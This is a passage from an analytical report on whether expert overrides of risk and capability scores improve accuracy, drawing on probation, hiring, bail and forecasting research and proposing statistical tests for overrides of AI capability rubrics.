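*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that overrides of a related tool in Ontario also generally made predictions less accurate. Assessors changed 15.4% of risk levels, and 94.1% of those changes were upward. In Guay and Parent's study, officers lowered more levels than they raised and predictions still got worse, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation.

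#### The American study

The federal tool has 15 items and gives a score from 0 to 18. A score of 5 or less means low risk, and 13 or more means high risk, with two levels in between. Under federal policy, overrides should be fairly rare. An officer who wants one for discretionary reasons has to write a comprehensive justification, and a supervisor must approve every request. These rules make an override easier to examine later, and AI developers could reasonably copy them, but they did not prevent the overrides from making the predictions worse.

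Slightly more than half of the 27,480 overrides followed policies for whole categories of people, mainly those convicted of sex offences, so they test the policies more than they test any officer's insight. The other 13,228 were discretionary, and about half of those concerned people whom the tool had placed at the lowest level.

Police rearrested 15.0% of the people with discretionary overrides within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. This comparison is not entirely fair to the officers, who had mostly raised levels, because the people they chose had lower scores to begin with (6.1 on average against 7.4). In 2016, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten made a fairer comparison, between people whose level was changed and people who had the same original level and kept it. They used 58,524 assessments from the same system, 9.4% of which had an override. The two groups reoffended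 at about the same rate. The rates would have differed if the officers had been picking out the more dangerous people at each original level.

#### What the reviews add

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. This means that, given one case where the predicted outcome occurred and one where it did not, the original levels ranked the pair correctly about 67% of the time and the experts' levels 59%. The review concludes that assessors override frequently and that doing so does not improve prediction.

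Some of that fall may come from how the AUC works. Suppose officers move 100 people to high risk, 50 from low risk and 50 from moderate risk, and 10 of the low group and 20 of the moderate group reoffend. The original levels have an AUC of 0.62. After the override, all 100 people are at the same level, so the AUC is 0.5 no matter how they behave. But if 30% of people at the high level usually reoffend, "high" was the right level for this group on average. An AUC for overridden people alone doesn't show that. Analyses that include everyone have less of this problem, because a correct move ranks a person more accurately against everyone whose level stayed the same. Overrides reduced accuracy in those analyses too, including those by Wormith and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues.

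Reviews of sex offender assessments reach the same conclusion from fewer studies. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, left out adjusted scores because too few studies existed. Their expanded 2009 review found three studies, and adjusted scores predicted less well than unadjusted ones in all three. *Years of Predicting Dangerously* found five direct comparisons and no evidence that adjustments raised accuracy. These reviews probably share some studies, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

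### Hiring and bail

Overrides in hiring and bail are harder to check because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed or what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

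The study counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant although a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants. If they had made exceptions because they spotted something the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Green applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later also stayed longer than the yellow applicants chosen over them.

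Hoffman and colleagues had output records for some workers, and found no sign in them that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. Their results are averages, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined overrides by individual bail judges, who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

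To get these results, the researchers had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. They could do this because cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. In a simplified example with invented figures, a strict judge releases 70% of her defendants, and 14% of all the defendants she sees break the conditions of release. For a judge who releases 80%, the second figure is 18%, and for one who releases 90%, it is 22%. If the trend continues, it would be 26% for a judge who released everyone, which is an estimate for all defendants, including those whom real judges detain. This estimate is less certain than a direct count because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge.

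The better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events. A study of only the average judge would have missed them, and a rule against overrides would have kept them from using what they knew. The finding is still of limited use to a court that doesn't know which of its judges are in the better 10%.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

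The results from manufacturing and retail are much better for experts. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At each company, software predicted demand for a product, and planners could then change the prediction. On average, their changes made forecasts more accurate at three of the companies and less accurate at the fourth, a retailer.

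Large adjustments to forecasts tended to improve accuracy the most, while small ones often reduced it. A planner who learns that a supermarket chain is about to drop a product might cut the forecast from 1,000 units to 600. If the company then sells 650, the cut has reduced the error from 350 to 50. The same planner may have no particular reason to change another forecast from 1,000 to 1,030.

The success of the large adjustments is good evidence that planners based them on real information. A change unrelated to a forecast's error raises the average squared error by the square of the change, so a change of 30 units adds 900 and a change of 400 adds 160,000. If planners had been guessing, their largest adjustments would have done by far the most harm.

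A cap on the size of overrides would have limited the adjustments that helped most while allowing the small ones that often hurt. The companies might have done better with a minimum size, so that planners changed a forecast only when they had a reason to change it substantially. But the finding applies only where large changes follow specific news. Probation officers' overrides are always large, because they move people by whole levels on a four-level scale.

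Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Upward changes were more often in the wrong direction, which the study attributes to optimism. Probation officers also tend to raise risk levels, presumably out of fear. An officer is likely to be blamed if someone at the low level commits a serious crime, but few people will complain if the officer watches a harmless person too closely. In both jobs, people seem to err in the direction of their hopes or fears, so an organisation should be most sceptical of the changes its staff would find most comfortable.

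### Structured professional judgement

Some assessment tools have no formula to override. With the HCR-20, which clinicians use to assess the risk of violence, an assessor rates 20 factors covering the person's history, current mental state, and future circumstances such as housing and support. The assessor then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high without adding up the ratings. This approach is called structured professional judgement. Researchers can still add up the ratings and test whether the total predicts violence better than the assessor's judgement.

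Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) compared assessors' verdicts with numerical scores on the HCR-20, a violence risk checklist, for 100 forensic psychiatric patients whom hospitals had released into the community. The verdicts predicted violence and added information to the scores. This is one of the clearer results in favour of expert judgement, because the verdicts and the scores came from the same ratings. Agreement between raters was acceptable, with a weighted kappa of 0.61. However, the sample was small, and two of the researchers had helped to write the HCR-20.

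Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that, across 79 samples of sex offenders, structured judgement was on average more accurate than unstructured judgement and less accurate than mechanical scoring, although its results varied a good deal. In the 2009 version of their analysis, the average reoffender scored 0.67 standard deviations above the average non-reoffender on tools built from statistical evidence, compared with 0.46 for structured judgement and 0.42 for unstructured judgement. If scores are normally distributed, these differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.68, 0.63 and 0.62. Adding structure therefore improved accuracy very little when the final step was still left to judgement, although only a handful of the samples tested structured judgement.

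Other reviews have reached different results. A meta-analysis described by Palo Alto University found no significant difference in accuracy between mechanical tools and structured judgement. Ryland (2025) reviewed 29 studies of police tools, covering more than 256,000 people in nine countries, and found that the mechanical ones did better. Studies led by a tool's own developers also reported notably better performance than independent studies. This is a reason to discount the HCR-20 result somewhat, but it also applies to evidence favouring mechanical tools, since Hanson helped to develop Static-99, a widely used mechanical tool.

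None of these methods is very accurate. Ryland's average AUC was 0.67. In the meta-analysis that Palo Alto University describes, only 41% of the people whom violence risk tools rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence. Probation officers have seldom improved on such scores, even though scores this weak should leave experts plenty of room to do so.

OpenAI's method for setting capability levels is closer to the HCR-20 than to a score that experts can override, because its advisers look at a planned set of tests and then reach a holistic judgement. The research on structured judgement supports planning the tests in advance, but gives much weaker support for ending with a holistic judgement.

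### Information and feedback

Good adjustments seem to depend on information that the formula lacks. The better bail judges used such information, and a planner who knows about a lost customer also has it. But extra information is not enough. Sarbin's counsellors had interviewed every student, and the probation officers knew far more about the people they supervised than the 15 items recorded. An expert also has to know how much the information matters, which people usually learn from feedback.

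The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that, however confident an expert is, the expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them.

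Weather forecasters meet both conditions. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that, by the US National Weather Service's figures, its forecasters improved on computer guidance by about 25% for rainfall and 10% for temperature. They could check most predictions within days. The figures come from the forecasters' own agency and are old enough that they may not apply to today's computer models, but they show that experts can improve on a good formula regularly, not just in rare emergencies.

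A probation officer may wait two years to learn whether someone reoffended, and may have passed the case to a colleague by then. The feedback is also lopsided. The officer will hear about a low-risk person who commits a serious crime, but when someone raised to high risk doesn't reoffend, close supervision appears to have worked. An officer could therefore work for decades without discovering that most of their overrides were unnecessary.

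### Objections to the evidence

#### An override can change the outcome

An officer who raises someone's risk level usually arranges closer supervision too, which may prevent a crime. If people with an official risk of 20% really have a risk of 30%, and closer supervision cuts it by a third, 20% of them will reoffend and the correct overrides will look like mistakes. Closer supervision could also increase recorded reoffending by making it easier to catch people. Cohen and colleagues reduced that problem by leaving out arrests for technical violations, such as missing an appointment with the officer.

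The prevention argument is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the American results. People whom officers move to the high level should get much the same supervision as people whom the tool put there. If the two groups were equally dangerous, they should reoffend at similar rates. The 2016 study found that people with overrides reoffended about as often as others at their original level, and reoffending rates are generally higher at the tool's higher levels. Supervision could account for this only if it worked unusually well on the people whom officers had moved.

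Sales forecasts have a similar weakness. If a planner lowers a forecast, the company may make fewer units and then run out. Sales cannot exceed the stock, so the lower forecast will look accurate even if customers wanted more. This may partly explain why downward adjustments did so well.

#### Experts may have other aims

A court may care more about a rare sexual assault than about ten thefts. Wormith and colleagues found that 3.73% of the sex offenders they studied committed another recorded sex crime, while 44.1% committed a new offence of some kind. An officer who moves all of them up a risk level may know that most will not commit another sex crime and still think the extra supervision is worthwhile.

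That argument justifies the supervision but not the changed level. An officer who is worried about the harm a mistake would cause should record a precautionary classification instead. The argument also doesn't justify the changes that depended on characteristics unrelated to risk.

### What carries over to AI capability scores

People who assess AI have the same habits as officers, managers and planners, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. They will probably override scores too often, and more often in the direction that suits their position. A product team may find reasons to lower a level that would delay a release, while a safety team may raise levels because it would be blamed for a missed danger. Some assessors are also likely to be much better than others, and a company that knows only the average success of its overrides cannot tell which assessors to trust with them.

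An untested AI rubric still deserves less deference than a formula fitted to real outcomes, but the sex offender research suggests the difference may be small. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found no significant difference in accuracy between tools whose items came from statistics and tools whose items came from theory, as long as a fixed rule combined the items. A carefully written rubric may therefore compare better with expert opinion than its untested status suggests. But the theories behind those tools were based on decades of research on crime, and research on AI capabilities is much younger.

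AI systems also change much faster than the people whom probation officers assess. The American study used the same tool for five years, while OpenAI's flagship models improved eightfold on ARC-AGI-3 within a few months. Such rapid change can make a rubric outdated, and an expert who has noticed that a new model works differently may know something important that the rubric doesn't reflect. But it also makes the expert's experience outdated. An assessor who learned to spot when last year's models understated their abilities may be looking for signs that this year's models no longer show.

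The greatest difference between AI and these other fields is how much feedback experts get on their overrides. The American study examined more than 27,000 overrides, while a large AI developer might make a handful in a year. Someone deciding five overrides by coin toss would get at least four right nearly one time in five, so a short run of successes is poor evidence of skill. For the most dangerous capabilities, the outcome may never be known. If a company classifies a model as able to help with biological weapons and restricts it, the absence of an attack does not show whether the classification was right.

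AI developers have one advantage over a court, which cannot both release and detain the same defendant to compare the results. They can run the same model again on new tasks in a controlled setting, with and without its safeguards. They can therefore collect evidence about the systems they restrict as well as the ones they release, and at least for capabilities they can test safely, they need not wait for real-world outcomes.

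## How to test overrides of AI capability scores

An override made a level more accurate if later evidence about the system is closer to the reported level than to the level the rubric gave. It made the level more valid only if that evidence is also relevant to the decisions people use the level to make. A good test therefore starts by examining how a company uses scores to make decisions.

### From performance to decision

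The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as the strength of the argument that leads from what a test-taker did to a decision. He asks people who use a score to write down each step of that argument and look for evidence, especially where the argument is weakest. Here are the steps for the office system that passed 78 of 100 tasks.

| Step | Claim | What an override can repair | How an override can break it |
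|---|---|---|---|
| Performance to score | The 78 passes and 22 failures are right | Little, because marking mistakes call for a correction | By giving one system credit for near misses |
| Score to similar tasks | The system would pass about 78% of other tasks like these | Little, because only more tasks reduce the role of chance | By treating possible bad luck as a fact |
| Similar tasks to wider capability | It does real office work at level 2 | A good deal, if the assessor knows about work that the test leaves out | By relying on a vague impression |
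| Capability to decision | Nobody needs to approve its payments | Nothing that a precautionary classification would not do better | By changing the level to get the safeguards |

Overrides can help most with the inference to wider capability, but correcting that inference can still be useless for the decision. For example, an assessor may be right that the system negotiates well with suppliers, but if the company is using the level to decide whether somebody should check the system's payments, negotiating skill has little relevance. A test of the override should therefore look at how the system handles money.

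The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general threats to validity. A test can miss part of what it is meant to measure, as the office test misses half of office work, or it can measure something irrelevant, such as how well a system copes with an awkward file format. An override can reduce either problem or add to it. For example, an assessor who considers records of supplier negotiations fills a gap in the test, but one who is swayed by fluent explanations adds an irrelevant influence to the score.

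Both problems are common in AI benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used ADeLe's demand levels to check whether 20 benchmarks measure what their designers intended. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions' demand levels for that ability averaged at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. Only five were sensitive to any of the abilities their designers claimed to measure, and none was sensitive to all of them. MedCalcBench, for example, was meant to test medical calculation, but by this criterion it is sensitive only to attention and scanning, the ability to find the relevant details in a text. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a sound benchmark made of easy questions would fail them.

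Suppose an assessor sees a system fail on MedCalcBench because it overlooked a number in a long patient record. The assessor could reasonably suspect that the system calculates better than its score suggests. To test this, someone would have to give the system the right numbers and see whether it calculates correctly.

### Designing the test

The company can test its overrides in four steps:

1. It stores the reading and the reported level for every system, along with any overrides that the head of testing rejected.
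2. Before anyone has seen the results, it chooses an outside outcome, such as the quality of 50 jobs drawn at random from each system's first month in a real office.
3. Judges who know neither level place each system on the same scale, using only the outcome.
4. The company compares the errors of the readings with the errors of the reported levels in the overridden cases.

The outcome used to test an override can determine whether the override or the original score looks more accurate. Another 100 tasks of the same kinds would favour the original score, because they would have the same gaps as the original test. A second opinion from the assessor who made the override would favour the override. Performance on real office jobs is a fairer test of both, provided that the sample covers the kinds of work the company cares about.

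Judges must not know either level, because many jobs will be borderline and a judge who knows that the company reported level 3 is likely to find reasons to agree. The company should also remove the names of the system and its supplier, since a judge who has read about the system elsewhere may guess its level.

The comparison uses the overridden cases because the reading and the reported level are the same in all the others. The judges should also grade some unchanged cases to find out how often the readings are wrong when nobody objects.

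### A worked example

Suppose a company grades 200 systems on a five-level scale, and its assessors override 40 of the readings by one level each. These overrides move 22 systems closer to the level the judges later choose and 18 further away. Assume also that every wrong reading was off by one level, and that 40 of the 160 unchanged readings were wrong.

| Systems | Total error of readings | Total error of reported levels | Mean error before and after |
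|---|---|---|---|
| 40 overridden | 22 | 18 | 0.55, then 0.45 |
| 160 unchanged | 40 | 40 | 0.25, then 0.25 |
| All 200 | 62 | 58 | 0.31, then 0.29 |

The mean error falls by 0.10 level in the overridden cases and by 0.02 level overall. The company could truthfully say that overrides made its levels more accurate, but this is very weak evidence that its assessors have any skill. If each override were as likely to hurt as to help, there would still be 22 or more successes about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the assessors' success rate is about 40% to 70%, so their overrides could be quite good or somewhat harmful.

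If at least 26 of 40 overrides are successful, chance is an unlikely explanation, because unskilled assessors would do that well only about 4% of the time. Assessors who are right 70% of the time would reach 26 in about four tests out of five. If they are right only 55% of the time, the company would need roughly 600 overrides to have the same chance of detecting their skill. A company can therefore find out fairly soon whether its assessors are very good, but it may never have enough overrides to tell whether they are slightly better than chance.

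The company should choose the outcome in advance, because if it could pick from five unrelated outcomes afterwards, unskilled assessors would have a 19% chance of reaching 26 successes on at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that the 40 overrides are independent. If an assessor raised the scores of ten versions of one system for the same reason, all ten overrides will probably be right or wrong together, so they provide little more evidence than one. Unlike the mean error, the count of 22 against 18 does not require the levels to be equally far apart, so someone who distrusts averages of ordinal levels can rely on the count alone.

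### Overrides that lean in one direction

Probation officers mostly raised risk levels, and AI assessors may also override mostly in one direction. Suppose 30 of the 40 overrides raised a level and 10 lowered one.

| Override | Number | Closer | Further away | Unchanged readings with the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the level | 30 | 18 | 12 | 24 of 160 too low (15%) |
| Lowered the level | 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 of 160 too high (10%) |

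The assessors raised the level in 75% of their overrides. This roughly matches the errors in the readings, since 42 of the 62 wrong readings (68%) were too low. If the wrong readings had been evenly split between too low and too high, the company should have asked what the assessors stood to gain from higher levels.

The unchanged cases also help show whether the assessors could tell which readings were too low. The rubric's reading was too low in 60% of the cases where they raised the level, compared with 15% of the cases where they left it alone. If it had also been too low in 60% of the unchanged cases, raising levels at random would have worked just as well, and the problem would be with the rubric.

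The assessors were also good at spotting overrated systems. When they lowered a level, the reading had been too high 40% of the time, four times the rate in the unchanged cases. But these overrides still increased the error, because a one-level override reduces error only if it is right more than half the time. The company should use the assessors' suspicions to decide which systems to test again.

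The readings were 0.11 level too low on average and the reported levels only 0.01 too low, but the average size of the errors barely changed. The bias almost disappeared because the systems that assessors wrongly raised now offset those that are still underrated. Checking only the bias would have missed the remaining errors.

### The nearest evidence from AI

The closest studies on AI examined experts and rubrics separately. The OECD asked experts for predictions without giving them a score to change, and Zhou and colleagues measured how well rubric levels predict success without letting experts change them. Neither study compared a score with an expert's override of it, so neither tests overrides directly.

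#### The OECD experts' predictions

In 2021, the OECD's experts judged by majority vote that AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions and 66% of the numeracy questions in the Survey of Adult Skills, although they disagreed sharply about numeracy. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reports that the majority of the original 11 experts expected AI to be able to answer every question in both tests by 2026. The four specialists who joined later expected the same for numeracy.

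Nobody seems to have published a current model's results on this survey, so the closest substitute is PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) reports that two of OpenAI's GPT models did better than the average student in reading and science, and that their mathematics was improving quickly. In *PISA-Bench* (2025), which uses examples from the PISA tests, GPT-4o reached the highest possible score in reading. *PISA-Bench* calls its results indicative because few of the questions have a published difficulty. The models may also have seen some of the published examples in training.

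The experts' prediction therefore looks right for literacy. It is probably close for numeracy too, since a model that OpenAI says solved an open mathematical problem should be able to calculate a salesperson's travel claim. But the numeracy test also includes maps, graphs and pictures, and a model that excels at mathematics can still misread a chart.

An earlier forecast seems to have been much worse. In 2016, three experts predicted that by 2026 AI would answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions but only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. Their numeracy forecast was lower than what the full group of 11 thought AI could already do in 2016. If current models can answer nearly all of the hardest numeracy questions, that forecast was almost 60 percentage points too low. However, the three experts were looking ahead ten years instead of five. They had also been the most sceptical in the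 group about numeracy, so three others from the group might have given a very different forecast.

The success of the 2021 prediction is also weak evidence of the experts' skill. If AI can now answer everything, every expert who predicted a perfect score was right, whatever their reasons. The experts' ratings of AI as it was in 2021 would be a harder test, but those ratings described a system that nobody built, so they can't be checked. The OECD could still learn something by running current models on all 113 questions and comparing the result for each question with each expert's prediction for 2026.

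Even a perfect score would not show that an AI system has wider capability. In the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, some experts object that an education test may not measure the same general ability in an AI system as it does in a person.

#### How well ADeLe predicts success

Zhou and colleagues tested whether ADeLe's demand levels predict which questions a language model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on the model's past results. For each question, the forest's only inputs were the 18 demand levels and how hard the answer was to guess.

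They compared this with two predictors that used the question's wording. One was a random forest given a standard numerical summary of the words. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, which they fine-tuned on the questions' text and on whether the model being tested had answered them correctly.

The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well questions the model got right are ranked above ones it got wrong. The averages give more weight to the stronger models. For the harder versions of the test, the team kept whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data.

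| Questions from | Rubric levels | Retrained Llama | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the rubric levels predicted no better than the retrained Llama, but the forest that used them took only about four seconds to train for each model, while Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The rubric levels had an advantage on unfamiliar questions. On new benchmarks, the word summaries did slightly worse than a coin toss, presumably because they reflected quirks of the old ones. The rubric levels also gave more reliable probabilities, with an average error on new benchmarks of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for Llama and 11 for the word summaries.

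An AUC of 0.75 still means that the predictor gets one in four of these rankings backwards. It also did worse on new benchmarks for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (0.71) than for GPT-4o (0.83). Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which would have given the predictor more failures by the strongest models to learn from. This matters for assessing frontier systems, because the rubric currently predicts less well for them.

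Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper's main results is GPT-4o's AUC of 0.882 on familiar tasks. Its AUC on new tasks was 0.852, and an AUC is not the percentage of predictions that were right.

These results are good evidence that a score can predict wider capability, at least on other benchmark questions. They don't cover real office work, and the predictor learned from each model's detailed results instead of a single reported level. But they do provide a baseline for experts to beat. Before a system attempts a new benchmark, an assessor could predict its success on several hundred questions, and the company could compare those predictions with the rubric's.

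This exercise would produce hundreds of outcomes in a day, while a company might wait years for 40 overrides. The exercise would show whether the assessor knows something about the system that the rubric leaves out, but not whether the assessor can tell when that knowledge justifies an override.

### Why these tests are hard to run

#### Models disappear

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI released its next flagship model in September. An outcome that takes a year to arrive will be about a system that few people still use. It can still be useful, because the test is partly of the assessors, who will judge the next system too. But the company should prefer outcomes that arrive within weeks, and arrange to keep access to old versions so that judges can examine them later.

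#### Safeguards change what happens

If an override raises the office system to level 3, a person has to approve its payments. That person may stop a payment to the wrong supplier, so the accounts will show no mistake. Judges should therefore grade all the payments the system proposed, including any that were stopped. Where either set of safeguards would be acceptable, the company could choose between them at random for a trial period, so that the choice doesn't depend on the assessor's opinion of the system.

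Testing on real targets is too risky for capabilities such as hacking. Testers would instead have to compare the rubric's level and the expert's level with what the model does in an isolated simulation, with its safeguards removed. This is a weaker test, because success against simulated targets may not carry over to real ones.

#### Developers have a stake in the result

A developer that wants to defend a level can publish only the overrides that turned out well, or choose lenient judges. It could make its results more believable by giving an outside body the readings, the reported levels and the chosen outcome before the judging begins. The outside body would then pick the judges and publish every case, including the failures. The developer could still do most of the work itself.

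#### Levels stop being comparable over time

The OECD's numeracy ratings show how easily a change in experts' judgement can look like a change in technology. Between 2016 and 2021, the majority rating for the whole numeracy test fell by 14 percentage points, which the OECD calls implausible. Among the six experts who took part both times, the majority rating rose at every level of difficulty, from 20% to 60% on the hardest questions. But one of the six lowered his average rating from 70% to 2% because he had a more general system in mind in 2021.

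Repeated overrides can distort a company's records. If a generous assessor grades one version of a system and a strict one grades the next, the reported level may fall even though the system has improved. The company should publish the rubric scores without overrides as a separate series. It can also ask assessors to regrade a few old systems each year without telling them the earlier levels, which would show whether their standards have drifted.

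### When the rubric is at fault

Overrides can be useful even when tests find that they make individual levels less accurate, because they can show where the rubric is wrong. Fitch's repeated additions after the 2020 recession, for example, showed where its rating model was wrong.

The reasons for the overrides matter more than their number. If 40 overrides cite 40 unrelated reasons, the assessors may dislike following a rule. If 15 of the 40 instead raise a level because of near misses on expense claims, either the rubric is too harsh on those claims or the assessors are too lenient about these near misses. Results from real offices can help to distinguish the two explanations, because if the rubric is too harsh, systems with many near misses should do better there than other systems with the same number of passes.

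If a company decides to award half a point for each near miss, it has to apply that rule to every system it has graded, including those whose scores no assessor tried to raise.

| System | Passes | Near misses | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which an assessor raised to level 3 | 78 | 6 | 81 |
| B, an older system at level 2 | 74 | 14 | 81 |
| C, an older system at level 3 | 80 | 2 | 81 |

With the old cutoff of 80, all three systems are now at level 3. System B had more than twice as many near misses as A, but nobody proposed an override for it. Assessors tend to examine the failures of systems just below a cutoff, so they are likely to miss a case like this.

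The company also has to reconsider the cutoff, because partial credit makes 80 easier to reach. If the average system gains four points, a cutoff of 84 would be about as strict as the old one, and all three systems would be at level 2. In that case, A's near misses would not justify raising it above the others, since it gained less from them than the average system did. To choose between 80 and 84, the company should check which one better separates systems that do well in real offices from those that don't.

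It should then check the new rule on systems that weren't used to write it. A rule written to fit 15 overrides will match those overrides whether or not they were right. The old near-miss overrides should lapse once the new version takes effect, or system A will get credit for the same mistakes twice.

To rescore a system, the company needs a record of its attempts, because readers can't tell from a total of 74 how many failures were near misses. If the company hasn't kept the attempts, it can run the old system again. If the supplier has withdrawn the system, the company should keep the old level on record with the version number of the rules used, and should not compare it directly with levels scored under the new rules. Scoring a few systems that are still available under both versions would at least show readers how far the new rules moved levels.

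A company that extends a scale upwards faces the same problem. Zhou and colleagues propose keeping each ADeLe rubric for levels up to 5+ and writing another for levels 5 to 10+. Raters would apply the new rubric only to questions already at 5+. Every question below level 5 would keep its level, so most old results would remain comparable. But some questions now at level 5 could move to 6 or 7, and an older model that had solved many of them would need a new ability estimate.
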